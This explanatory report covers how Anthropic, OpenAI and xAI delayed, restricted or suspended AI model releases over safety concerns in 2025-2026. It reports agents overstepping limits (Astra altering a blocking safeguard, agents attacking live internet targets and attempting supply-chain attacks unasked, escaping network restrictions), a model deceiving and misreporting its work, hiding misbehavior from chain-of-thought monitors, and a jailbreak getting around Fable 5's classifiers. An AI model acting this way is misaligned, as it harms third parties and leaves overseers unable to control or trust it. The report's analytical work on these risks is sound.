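All three regulators kept some control after letting the services return. The Garante had reserved the right to intervene again, urgently if necessary, and the Rome court noted that EU law still allows national authorities to take provisional measures in emergencies. Italy could therefore probably impose another temporary ban, but Ireland would normally decide any fine for a cross-border violation. Indonesia's ministry can block Grok again if X breaks its commitments, without waiting for another country's regulator.

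## Release with dangerous uses blocked or limited to vetted users: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Both companies blocked the most dangerous uses for the public and gave a small number of vetted users more freedom. These restrictions were narrower than those considered by regulators in Italy, Malaysia and Indonesia, who had to decide whether an entire service could return to their countries.

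### One model with several sets of limits

Skill at finding security flaws is hard to separate from skill at programming. Anthropic attributes the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it restricted in spring 2026, to the model's general strength in coding. A model that can understand and change complex software can also find and fix its flaws. Removing this ability through training would probably make the model a worse programmer. Defenders would also lose a useful tool, because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it.

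Both companies therefore left the ability in the model and restricted who could use it. Classifiers check ordinary customers' requests for signs of dangerous use. If they find any, the system refuses the request or passes it to a weaker model. The developer relaxes these checks for vetted customers, such as a company that maintains a web browser, so they can get a full answer to the same request from the same model.

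Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without these checks. The table shows the main levels of access.

| Model and level | Who gets it | Treatment of risky cybersecurity requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The public | A weaker model answers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A small group of security and infrastructure organizations | Some safeguards lifted |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | Paying ChatGPT users and business customers | Some defensive work allowed, writing attack code blocked |
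| GPT-6 Astra, cautious setting | Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | A wider range refused |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue | A few testers first, then approved defenders | More advanced defensive work allowed |

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. It called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing code, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The model had already found thousands of *zero-day* vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. *Claude Mythos Preview & Project Glasswing* links the limited release to the risk of misuse. It cites Anthropic's results on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, scored 66.6%.

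Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Claude Mythos Preview, its first for a model that it wasn't selling to the public. WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes Anthropic's position that it did not "plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available" but eventually wanted people to be able to use models of that class safely. The hold therefore applied to any model that capable, and Anthropic could release a later one once it had good enough safeguards, even if it never released Mythos Preview to the public.

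The partners belonged to Project Glasswing, a consortium that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. This gave the delay a purpose besides building safeguards. Once people install a partner's repair, nobody can exploit that flaw on their machines, with this model or a rival's. But Anthropic's count of thousands of vulnerabilities is a count of flaws the model had found, and getting a repair onto every affected machine often takes longer than finding the flaw.

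Meanwhile, Anthropic tested its safeguards on a less capable model. Claude Opus 4.7 was its first model to ship with automatic blocks on prohibited and high-risk cybersecurity uses, and Anthropic expected to learn from how the blocks performed. Real customers could expose mistakes in them while only its partners had access to the more dangerous model. In the timing formula, this makes F earlier, because the developer can learn how its classifiers behave in ordinary use before launching the dangerous model.

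### The public version

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public version. Also on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to those who already had Mythos Preview, and said it would deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government.

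The two models differ only in their safeguards, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Fable 5 does not answer requests about security, biology, chemistry or *distillation*, which means training another model on its output. It also gives deliberately weaker answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. These restrictions cover much more than cyberattacks, the concern that had kept Mythos Preview from the public. Blocking distillation also protects Anthropic's business, since a rival could otherwise copy some of the model's abilities.

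When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship, answers in place of Fable 5. Anthropic estimated that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A mistake by ChatGPT's voice filter ended the conversation, but a Fable 5 user whose harmless question is flagged still gets an answer from a fairly strong model. Anthropic could therefore accept classifiers that flag too many harmless requests.

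The average is a poor guide for people who work in the restricted fields, since a biologist could trigger a handover in most sessions while a novelist might never trigger one. VKTR reports that Anthropic admitted the safeguards were conservative and would sometimes block harmless requests. Most questions about biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being, because Anthropic feared that advanced AI could help well-resourced attackers.

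Before the launch, Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, offering outsiders money for reporting faults. A bounty can turn up attacks that the developer's staff would not think of, but finding no serious attack doesn't prove that none exists. Within three days of the launch, the US government was objecting to a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

### The suspension in June

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. It used its export-control powers, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (*Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026), presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Its other models stayed online.

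The concern was a jailbreak that could get around Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and worked only in some cases. Anthropic's reviewers found that it exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that Anthropic had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A US official confirmed the directive, but the public description of the jailbreak came from Anthropic.

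That makes the dispute hard to judge. If Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately, closing two products worldwide was a severe response to a small fault. OpenAI had made a similar comparison to justify releasing gpt-oss. But an attacker may benefit from a stronger model even if a weaker one can do the demonstrated task, and a narrow jailbreak is a reason to look for wider ones. Fable 5 had the abilities that Anthropic had withheld from the public in April, and the classifiers were the main difference between it and Mythos 5.

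Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" because it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). That account doesn't link the designation to the June directive, which came from a different department, but the designation gives skeptics a reason to ask whether the jailbreak was the only motive for the directive.

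### How Fable 5 came back

Mythos 5 returned first, to a limited group of US organizations that the government approved on 26 June. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had relaxed the controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed it (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 came back online on 1 July.

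Accounts differ on how complete the return was. GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* says access returned on Anthropic's own platforms and on cloud services, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions only platforms that Anthropic controls. American Companies' *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic Claude* says customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds still had no confirmed date for regaining access.

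American Companies also reports that Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocked the disputed technique in more than 99% of tested attempts. But an attacker can try more than once. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded, each independently of the others, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, although Anthropic could notice the repeated attempts and close the account. The 99% figure also covers only the technique that the government had flagged, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

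### Whether the safeguards set Fable 5's dates

If Anthropic's statements in April were sincere, it would not have released a model of this class to the public in June without safeguards. So the classifiers made the release possible, but it is less clear that they were the last thing the release was waiting for.

The simultaneous launch of Mythos 5 is evidence that the classifiers didn't delay Fable 5. Mythos 5 went to organizations that already had its predecessor, and it needed fewer safeguards. If the underlying model had been ready in May and Anthropic had still been working on the classifiers for Fable 5, it could have given Mythos 5 to those organizations then. They didn't get it until 9 June, when Fable 5 was also released, which suggests that the model was finished last. But Anthropic may have held Mythos 5 back for a few weeks to announce both versions together.

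VKTR reports that Anthropic put a safe and quick release ahead of precise restrictions, which suggests that its broad classifiers saved time. Classifiers that could tell a student's biology question from a weapons maker's would have taken longer to build, and Anthropic would have had to delay Fable 5 or leave biology out of it some other way. The broad classifiers probably allowed a release around the day the model was ready, but nobody outside the company can say how many weeks they saved.

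Before Fable 5 returned in July, the model was finished and Anthropic's customers were waiting, so the government's decision was the last blocker. It is less clear what the government was waiting for. On 26 June it let some US organizations have Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, because it could approve each recipient. The public got Fable 5 five days later, with a new classifier. This order would make sense if the classifier was a condition for general access, in which case a faster repair would have brought Fable 5 back sooner.

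The government may also have wanted something besides the classifier. In September, Lutnick told Axios that he trusted Anthropic because it had "done what we asked", according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*. No one can check from that remark which request mattered or when Anthropic met it, whereas the Italian authority published its nine demands for ChatGPT.

Anthropic divided its next models the same way, releasing Claude Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September and restricting Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted organizations, as *How to Use Claude Mythos* explains. By then the government had moved from suspending models to helping decide who could use them, and it had co-written the access program for Mythos 5.1's biology abilities.

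### OpenAI's warning in August

OpenAI named its concern about GPT-6 Astra before it was sure the concern was justified. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it announced that tests over the previous few days had left it unable to rule out the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. It had reached that conclusion the night before. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can do either of the following:

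- find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal

Because a Critical model needs safeguards even during development, OpenAI tightened its internal security. It ran tests in isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and added encryption for the weights. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and had monitors check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it worked as an agent, including during training.

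Over the next three and a half weeks, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from its training data. So OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

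In the most realistic tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to break in. They supervised the model for safety but could not offer it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that worked on a copy without some of the browser's protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In a similar test on an operating system, Astra gained full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

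Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found severe flaws in phones, browsers and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions. Its explanation of Astra's rating most closely follows the first, which is the only one that requires success against "many" hardened systems, but the expert tests involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI still designated the model Critical on 1 September. Given what Astra did to those two products, that was more cautious than waiting for successful attacks on more systems.

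### Separating the fix from the training pauses

OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer, and press reports often conflated the pauses. Some followed the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. The table lists each pause separately, based on OpenAI's account of 1 September, its August warning and Astra's system card.

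| What OpenAI held up | Reason | When it resumed | Likely effect on Astra's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some frontier training, including some of Astra's | To secure its training systems after the Hugging Face attack | After two weeks, on a smaller scale and under stricter controls | Possible delay |
| Internal Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | Astra might be Critical | As each piece of work complied | Possible delay |
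| Large training runs for future versions of Astra | To set higher safety standards for the training environment | 28 August for the large frontier run | Little or none |
| Parts of Astra's own release | To strengthen and test protections against misuse and unauthorized actions | Rollout began on 3 September | Direct delay |

OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later. But the runs it had held back were for later versions, so the model that customers received in September didn't depend on them.

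The separation isn't perfect, because the Hugging Face attack also changed what OpenAI thought it had to fix. OpenAI now planned for the danger that a criminal might use Astra to attack a hospital or a bank, and for the danger that Astra might attack something on its own while trying to finish a legitimate task. Securing the training systems helped with the second danger inside the company, and OpenAI based its monitoring for customers on what it had built for its own staff.

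### What OpenAI changed before the release

To deal with misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. On a set of prompts designed to extract forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the prompts come from programs OpenAI built to attack its models, so these rates don't describe ordinary users. Classifiers check requests the model doesn't refuse, and staff look for abusive accounts afterward.

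A single request may not reveal an attack, because someone can ask for help understanding a program one day, ask about one of its flaws the next, and open another account for the last step. OpenAI included attacks split up this way in its threat model. For users it considers high risk, OpenAI now monitors more of their activity together and has Astra refuse many requests that the model would normally allow.

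To reduce the risk from Astra's own behavior, OpenAI tried to train it to respect limits and added a monitor that can stop a task. OpenAI then tested the training on tasks designed to be difficult. In one test, a warning or access restriction blocked the model's progress. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. In another, OpenAI placed a tempting target beside a nearly impossible hacking puzzle, much as in the Hugging Face case. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none.

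These results are encouraging, but the planted-target test covered only two services. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a model with no failures in such a test may still fail elsewhere. OpenAI also simulated Astra's behavior on 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. Its monitor flagged 34 serious cases, down from 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, a user had asked Astra to deploy emergency changes, and Astra altered a safeguard that would have stopped it.

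### What legitimate users lost

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first interfere with legitimate work more than intended. The monitor can stop long tasks that have nothing to do with security. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API ends. In biology, Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of the harmless requests in a test set, twice the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of safe responses to the most dangerous requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%.

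The limits hurt security workers most. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that, at launch, Astra could review code for weaknesses but would not create attack code. Defenders sometimes need such code to prove that a flaw is real and that their repair works. In OpenAI's tests, Daybreak Blue raised the completion rate for finding, analyzing and patching vulnerabilities to 100%, so the standard version was refusing some work the model could do.

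Vetted access can still be misused. OpenAI's threat model includes criminals who take over a trusted account and approved users who go beyond their permitted work. Fewer people can attempt this than can open an ordinary account, but those who succeed get more from the model. A developer that admits more defenders to make the system fairer also creates more accounts worth stealing.

### Whether the safeguards set Astra's date

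OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections. This is better evidence that safety work delayed a release than there is for ChatGPT's voice mode, which was postponed for three stated reasons. The safeguards were therefore most likely the last thing holding up Astra's September release.

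The length of the delay is harder to work out, because OpenAI had announced no earlier date. It reached its conclusion about the Critical level on the evening of 6 August and released Astra 28 days later, so its response to that finding delayed the release by at most four weeks. The delay was probably shorter. In early August, OpenAI was still calling Astra an "upcoming" model and had only just run the tests that led to the finding, so ordinary launch work may have taken some of August anyway. The earlier two-week training pause could also have delayed the release, but it had a different cause.

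OpenAI would have needed much longer if it had started from nothing. It had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, when it first treated a model as High, and it adapted the external monitor from the internal one. Withholding the most advanced security work saved more time, because OpenAI could release the rest of the model without first building safeguards that could distinguish defenders from attackers. This probably brought the release forward by weeks or more for everyone who wanted Astra for writing, research or ordinary programming.

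Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a staged rollout that began with a limited set of organizations and was to reach paying ChatGPT users and cloud customers in the following days. For enterprise accounts, the model stayed off until an administrator enabled it. Approved defenders could not use the abilities that had caused the concern until Daybreak Blue expanded.

OpenAI waited for its own safeguards before releasing Astra, but it evidently did not require outside testers to finish checking them first. Apollo Research had three days to examine a near-final version of the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, could not finish its planned tests of how well monitors would catch the model during long tasks, and was still running follow-up experiments on one of its most worrying results when OpenAI launched Astra.

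Competition may have sped up Astra's release. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the day OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating, two days before Astra's rollout began. This may have given OpenAI a reason to hurry, but OpenAI had already said in its announcement that the release would come soon, and there is no direct evidence that Anthropic's launch changed the date.

### Attacks that no user asked for

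Vetting and classifiers are mainly ways to stop people with bad intentions, so they do less to prevent a model from attacking a stranger's computer when its user never asked it to.

In one of AISI's routine tests, agents given a cybersecurity challenge took harmful action against real people and organizations on the live internet. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, which used several models. AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

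The 17 of 19 figure doesn't show that Mythos 5 is eight times as dangerous as OpenAI's model, because the comparison depends on how many runs each one had, and one run can include several actions. The case is still a problem for tiered access, because checking a customer's identity and purpose doesn't protect against harm the customer never intended. A government testing institute is about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could find, and the harm didn't come from anything the institute wanted.

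AISI tested Astra in a full simulation, so nothing the model did could reach a real system. It gave the model a difficult security challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI was checking whether the model would attempt a *supply-chain attack* without being asked. In such an attack, someone hides malicious code in a component that many other programs use.

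In OpenAI's launch results, Astra showed this behavior in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Explicit instructions therefore prevented most cases, but users don't usually list everything an agent must not attack.

On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's own tests, however, had found that Astra overstepped its limits much less than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be right. An attack like this takes skill as well as willingness, so the older models may have done it less often partly because they were less able to. The test situations also differed, and training that teaches a model to leave a planted target alone may not carry over to an open-source project on a simulated internet.

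AISI's results do not predict what Astra will do for customers, because AISI deliberately put the model in a difficult situation and customers use it with a monitor that can stop a task. Astra also often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake, which it was. The results would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked this out, but AISI did not know whether it did. AISI noted that in earlier real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before they acted.

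### Reasoning that has become harder to monitor

OpenAI's monitor is meant to catch the behavior that AISI found. It inspects Astra's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes before it acts. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra is less likely to write down evidence of its own misbehavior and better able to control what its reasoning contains. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

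The weakness has limits. In OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught far more misbehavior than those with access only to the reasoning, and the monitor OpenAI runs for customers has access to both. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the risk may mostly concern misbehavior that takes little planning. AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it escape monitoring, but did not test whether it could do so.

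OpenAI released Astra anyway because its other tests suggested that the model was less likely to misbehave in the first place. That argument depends on tests that Astra increasingly recognizes as tests. In the simulated coding tasks, its reasoning showed this awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded those cases, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This is some reassurance, but the check can't detect awareness that the model doesn't write down. Apollo found awareness in about half of its samples at the model's highest effort setting, and concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not strong evidence either way.

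None of this was part of the concern OpenAI named on 7 August, and OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released the model. It promised not to accept further losses beyond a limit, which it did not specify, unless it had new ways to show that a model behaves well when it is not being tested.

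## What happens when the concern is not fixed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after adding safeguards. Later that month it canceled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model had behaved in internal tests. A fix saves time only if the developer would otherwise have waited, and the most direct test of that is what developers do when no fix arrives. OpenAI has held back three products when no fix arrived, though it also had commercial reasons. xAI launched Grok 4 without waiting, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules that let them stop waiting if a competitor goes ahead.

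### GPT-6.1 Astra

Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. Most of what outsiders know about its two faults, overstepping its instructions and misreporting its work, comes from the Wall Street Journal. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays the finding that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services without asking, even when this could be unsafe. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than the previous version on two safety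 evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify. Without the evaluations' names or scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far below the standard the model fell.

Canceling the launch hurt OpenAI commercially. The news came a day before its developer conference, where a new flagship would have attracted attention. In the weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on some coding tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on a widely used overall index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

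But OpenAI still had new models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and it released GPT-6.1 Sol at about the time of the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Sol's price was a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's, according to Mynavi News. So OpenAI cancelled one model rather than the whole 6.1 generation. GPT-6.1 Sol may have behaved better in the same tests, or OpenAI may have accepted worse behavior from a less capable model.

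A launch that autumn would also have been risky for the business. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI had just told the New York Times that its agents had targeted websites of two federal agencies, and that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. A more deceptive agent could have made both problems worse. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, which gave them reason to ship quickly but also to avoid a scandal.

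A pause in OpenAI's work may also have made the October date impossible to meet. After an agent got past its network restrictions in September, OpenAI paused training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant for long tasks that depend on tools, so OpenAI could hardly have finished testing it during the pause. This makes the cancellation somewhat weaker evidence that OpenAI held back a finished product.

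Engadget reports that OpenAI will reuse the shelved release's base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the faults, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behavior. A base model is the result of the first and usually most expensive stage of training, before the developer shapes the model's conduct. If OpenAI can keep the base model, shelving a release costs much less than it sounds. The episode doesn't show what OpenAI would do if the fault lay in the base model.

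GPT-6.1 Astra was still unreleased in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which carried its own risk. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the newer model High for speeding up AI research, making it the first model with that rating OpenAI has released to customers. OpenAI also had to change which high-risk requests the model refuses, after finding that the model resisted jailbreaks less well. thezvi credits OpenAI with extra monitoring but doubts that this would be enough when it mattered most.

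### Voice Engine

Voice Engine can copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI developed it in late 2022 and later used it to make the preset voices in ChatGPT and its API. OpenAI says it hired professional actors for those voices. On 29 March 2024, OpenAI previewed the cloning ability but said it would not release it widely yet. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) cites the potential for misuse, particularly in an election year.

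The fear had a recent basis, since authorities in New Hampshire were investigating robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice (Fortune, 2024). But several startups already sold voice cloning, so scammers could use those services instead. OpenAI withheld its own tool anyway, as it had with GPT-2. It could still make money from the technology because it was already selling preset voices made with it.

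Much of the harm fell on people with good uses for the tool. OpenAI let a small group of partners test it from late 2023. Doctors at Lifespan, a health system in Rhode Island, used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumor. They worked from a video she had made for a school project. Patients outside such trials could not get the same help from OpenAI.

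OpenAI thought any broadly released voice cloning service should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and should have a "no-go" list that blocks voices too similar to those of prominent people. TechCrunch's *A year later, OpenAI still hasn't released its voice cloning tool* (March 2025) reported that the tool, Voice Engine, was still in a limited preview, and gave misuse and regulatory scrutiny as the likely reasons.

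Some customers have since gained access to voice cloning through a feature called Custom Voices. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to it in December 2025, nearly 21 months after the Voice Engine preview. OpenAI still limited it to eligible customers, "to ensure safe use", and that limit still applied in late October 2026. OpenAI's developer guide to the feature does not mention Voice Engine, so the underlying model may be different.

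The guide describes something close to the first condition. The speaker must record a set sentence giving consent, and the voice in the sample must match the voice in that recording. This stops someone from uploading a clip of a politician's speech alongside a recording of themselves giving consent. It may not stop someone who uses another company's cloning tool to fake the politician's consent, because the voices would then match. The guide doesn't mention a no-go list. OpenAI may run one without describing it, but outsiders can't count that condition as met.

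OpenAI also sells custom voices that are not cloned from anyone. Any API customer can describe a voice, such as a warm adult voice with an American accent, and the system generates it. OpenAI forbids descriptions that ask for a named person's voice. These generated voices meet much of the commercial demand, so OpenAI has less reason to open cloning to everyone, and a better consent check might not bring a general release forward by much.

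### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for adults who had verified their age. According to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, OpenAI had meant to launch this "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026. The main safety condition was an age check that would keep minors out.

OpenAI began introducing age prediction worldwide in January 2026 but then postponed adult mode anyway. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now", including a more intelligent and more personal ChatGPT, and that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Later in March, OpenAI put the feature on indefinite hold. Less than a week earlier, it had closed its video app, Sora, as part of a move toward business products.

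OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Thubron reports that investors were worried about adult mode, and points to the scandal over Grok's sexualized images. OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in users' suicides, and Ryan Beiermeister, then its vice president of product policy, had spoken out against the plan.

ChatGPT's adult content option had been postponed repeatedly and still had no launch date on 6 September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). In August, OpenAI had begun using age detection for a different purpose, moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

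An age check can be accurate enough for the teen version but not for adult mode. Suppose that 100,000 minors use ChatGPT and the check mistakes 5% of them for adults. Under the present rules, those 5,000 minors get the ordinary version, which still restricts erotica. With adult mode, they could get erotica. Tom's Guide reports that the system has also mistaken some adults for teenagers, which matters less because it annoys the adults but doesn't expose children to erotica.

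OpenAI has not said how accurate the age check must be, so the age problem may still be unsolved. But the company said it delayed adult mode because of its priorities. Even if OpenAI perfected the check tomorrow, adult mode would probably still wait until the company wanted to sell it. In the timing formula, O is later than F, so a faster fix saves no time.

### Grok 4

xAI had a much more visible problem when it launched Grok 4. On 8 July 2025, the Grok account on X posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped the account from replying in text, and removed an instruction that had encouraged politically incorrect claims. It launched Grok 4 the following evening, as Elon Musk had already announced.

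On 12 July, xAI apologized and blamed a change to the software around the account on X. It said the change had been live for 16 hours, had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts, and was independent of the underlying language model. xAI removed the faulty code and rebuilt that part of the system. If this explanation is right, the company had little reason to delay Grok 4. But xAI published the explanation three days after the launch, so the public could not have used it to judge whether the launch was safe.

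The new model had related faults. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found reports about the July posts and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said and adopted his view. xAI acknowledged both faults on 15 July and changed the model's instructions, but did not publish a safety report until August.

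In this case, the concern was waived by the day the product was ready, so it did not delay the release. Faster repairs would have spared users several days of bad answers but would not have brought the launch forward. The case supports those who doubted the "halt assumption". It also shows a drawback of releasing a product before anyone has explained a fault, because the reports of one failure became material for the next.

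### Rules that let a competitor set the date

A company can decide in advance when it will stop waiting for a fix. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under that version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

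Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful one would lose the chance to study the most advanced models. Chris Painter, policy director at METR, told Time that he understood the policy change but worried about losing fixed thresholds, since danger could then rise gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Another objection is that a promise to pause matters most when a developer has the most to lose by pausing, and the new policy leaves Anthropic free to continue then.

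OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar clause since April 2025. It lets the company lower its safeguards under certain conditions if a rival releases a less protected system. OpenAI argues that its safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same help elsewhere. It says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the company, predicted such a race anyway and took the clause as a sign that competitive pressure governs OpenAI's decisions.

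OpenAI's argument that lower safeguards add no meaningful risk is strongest when its model can do no more than its rival's. The argument is weaker if OpenAI's model is easier to use or reaches many more people. OpenAI also makes this judgment itself and would benefit from reaching that conclusion.

Both rules make the waiver date depend on competitors rather than on the engineers working on the fix. Suppose a product is ready on day 60 and its fix will pass on day 90. A rival releases an unprotected model on day 65, and the company takes five days to confirm this and lower its own requirements, so it can release on day 70. If the rival had waited until day 80, the company could have released on day 85. If the rival had never released, the company would have waited until day 90 for the fix.

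If every leading developer follows a rule like this and none releases early, they can all wait until their fixes are ready. But one company without such a rule can end the wait for everyone by releasing its model. Each company also has to judge its rivals' models from outside, and a developer that wants to release has an incentive to conclude that it has lost its lead.

So far, the companies' actions have not followed directly from the rules. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public less than two months after dropping its pledge. It may still have been willing to wait without a promise, or it may have believed it was far enough ahead to delay. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its work on new models in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to continue. OpenAI's pause did not depend on Anthropic also pausing,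 but it lasted only weeks.

### Concerns that left no record

Outsiders can study a safety concern only if somebody makes it public. A developer that finds a problem and releases the model anyway has little reason to mention it, and one that cancels an unannounced model may not mention it either. OpenAI had not publicly promised GPT-6.1 Astra for October, so without the newspaper report and the company's confirmation, the clearest public sign might have been a gap in the version numbers.

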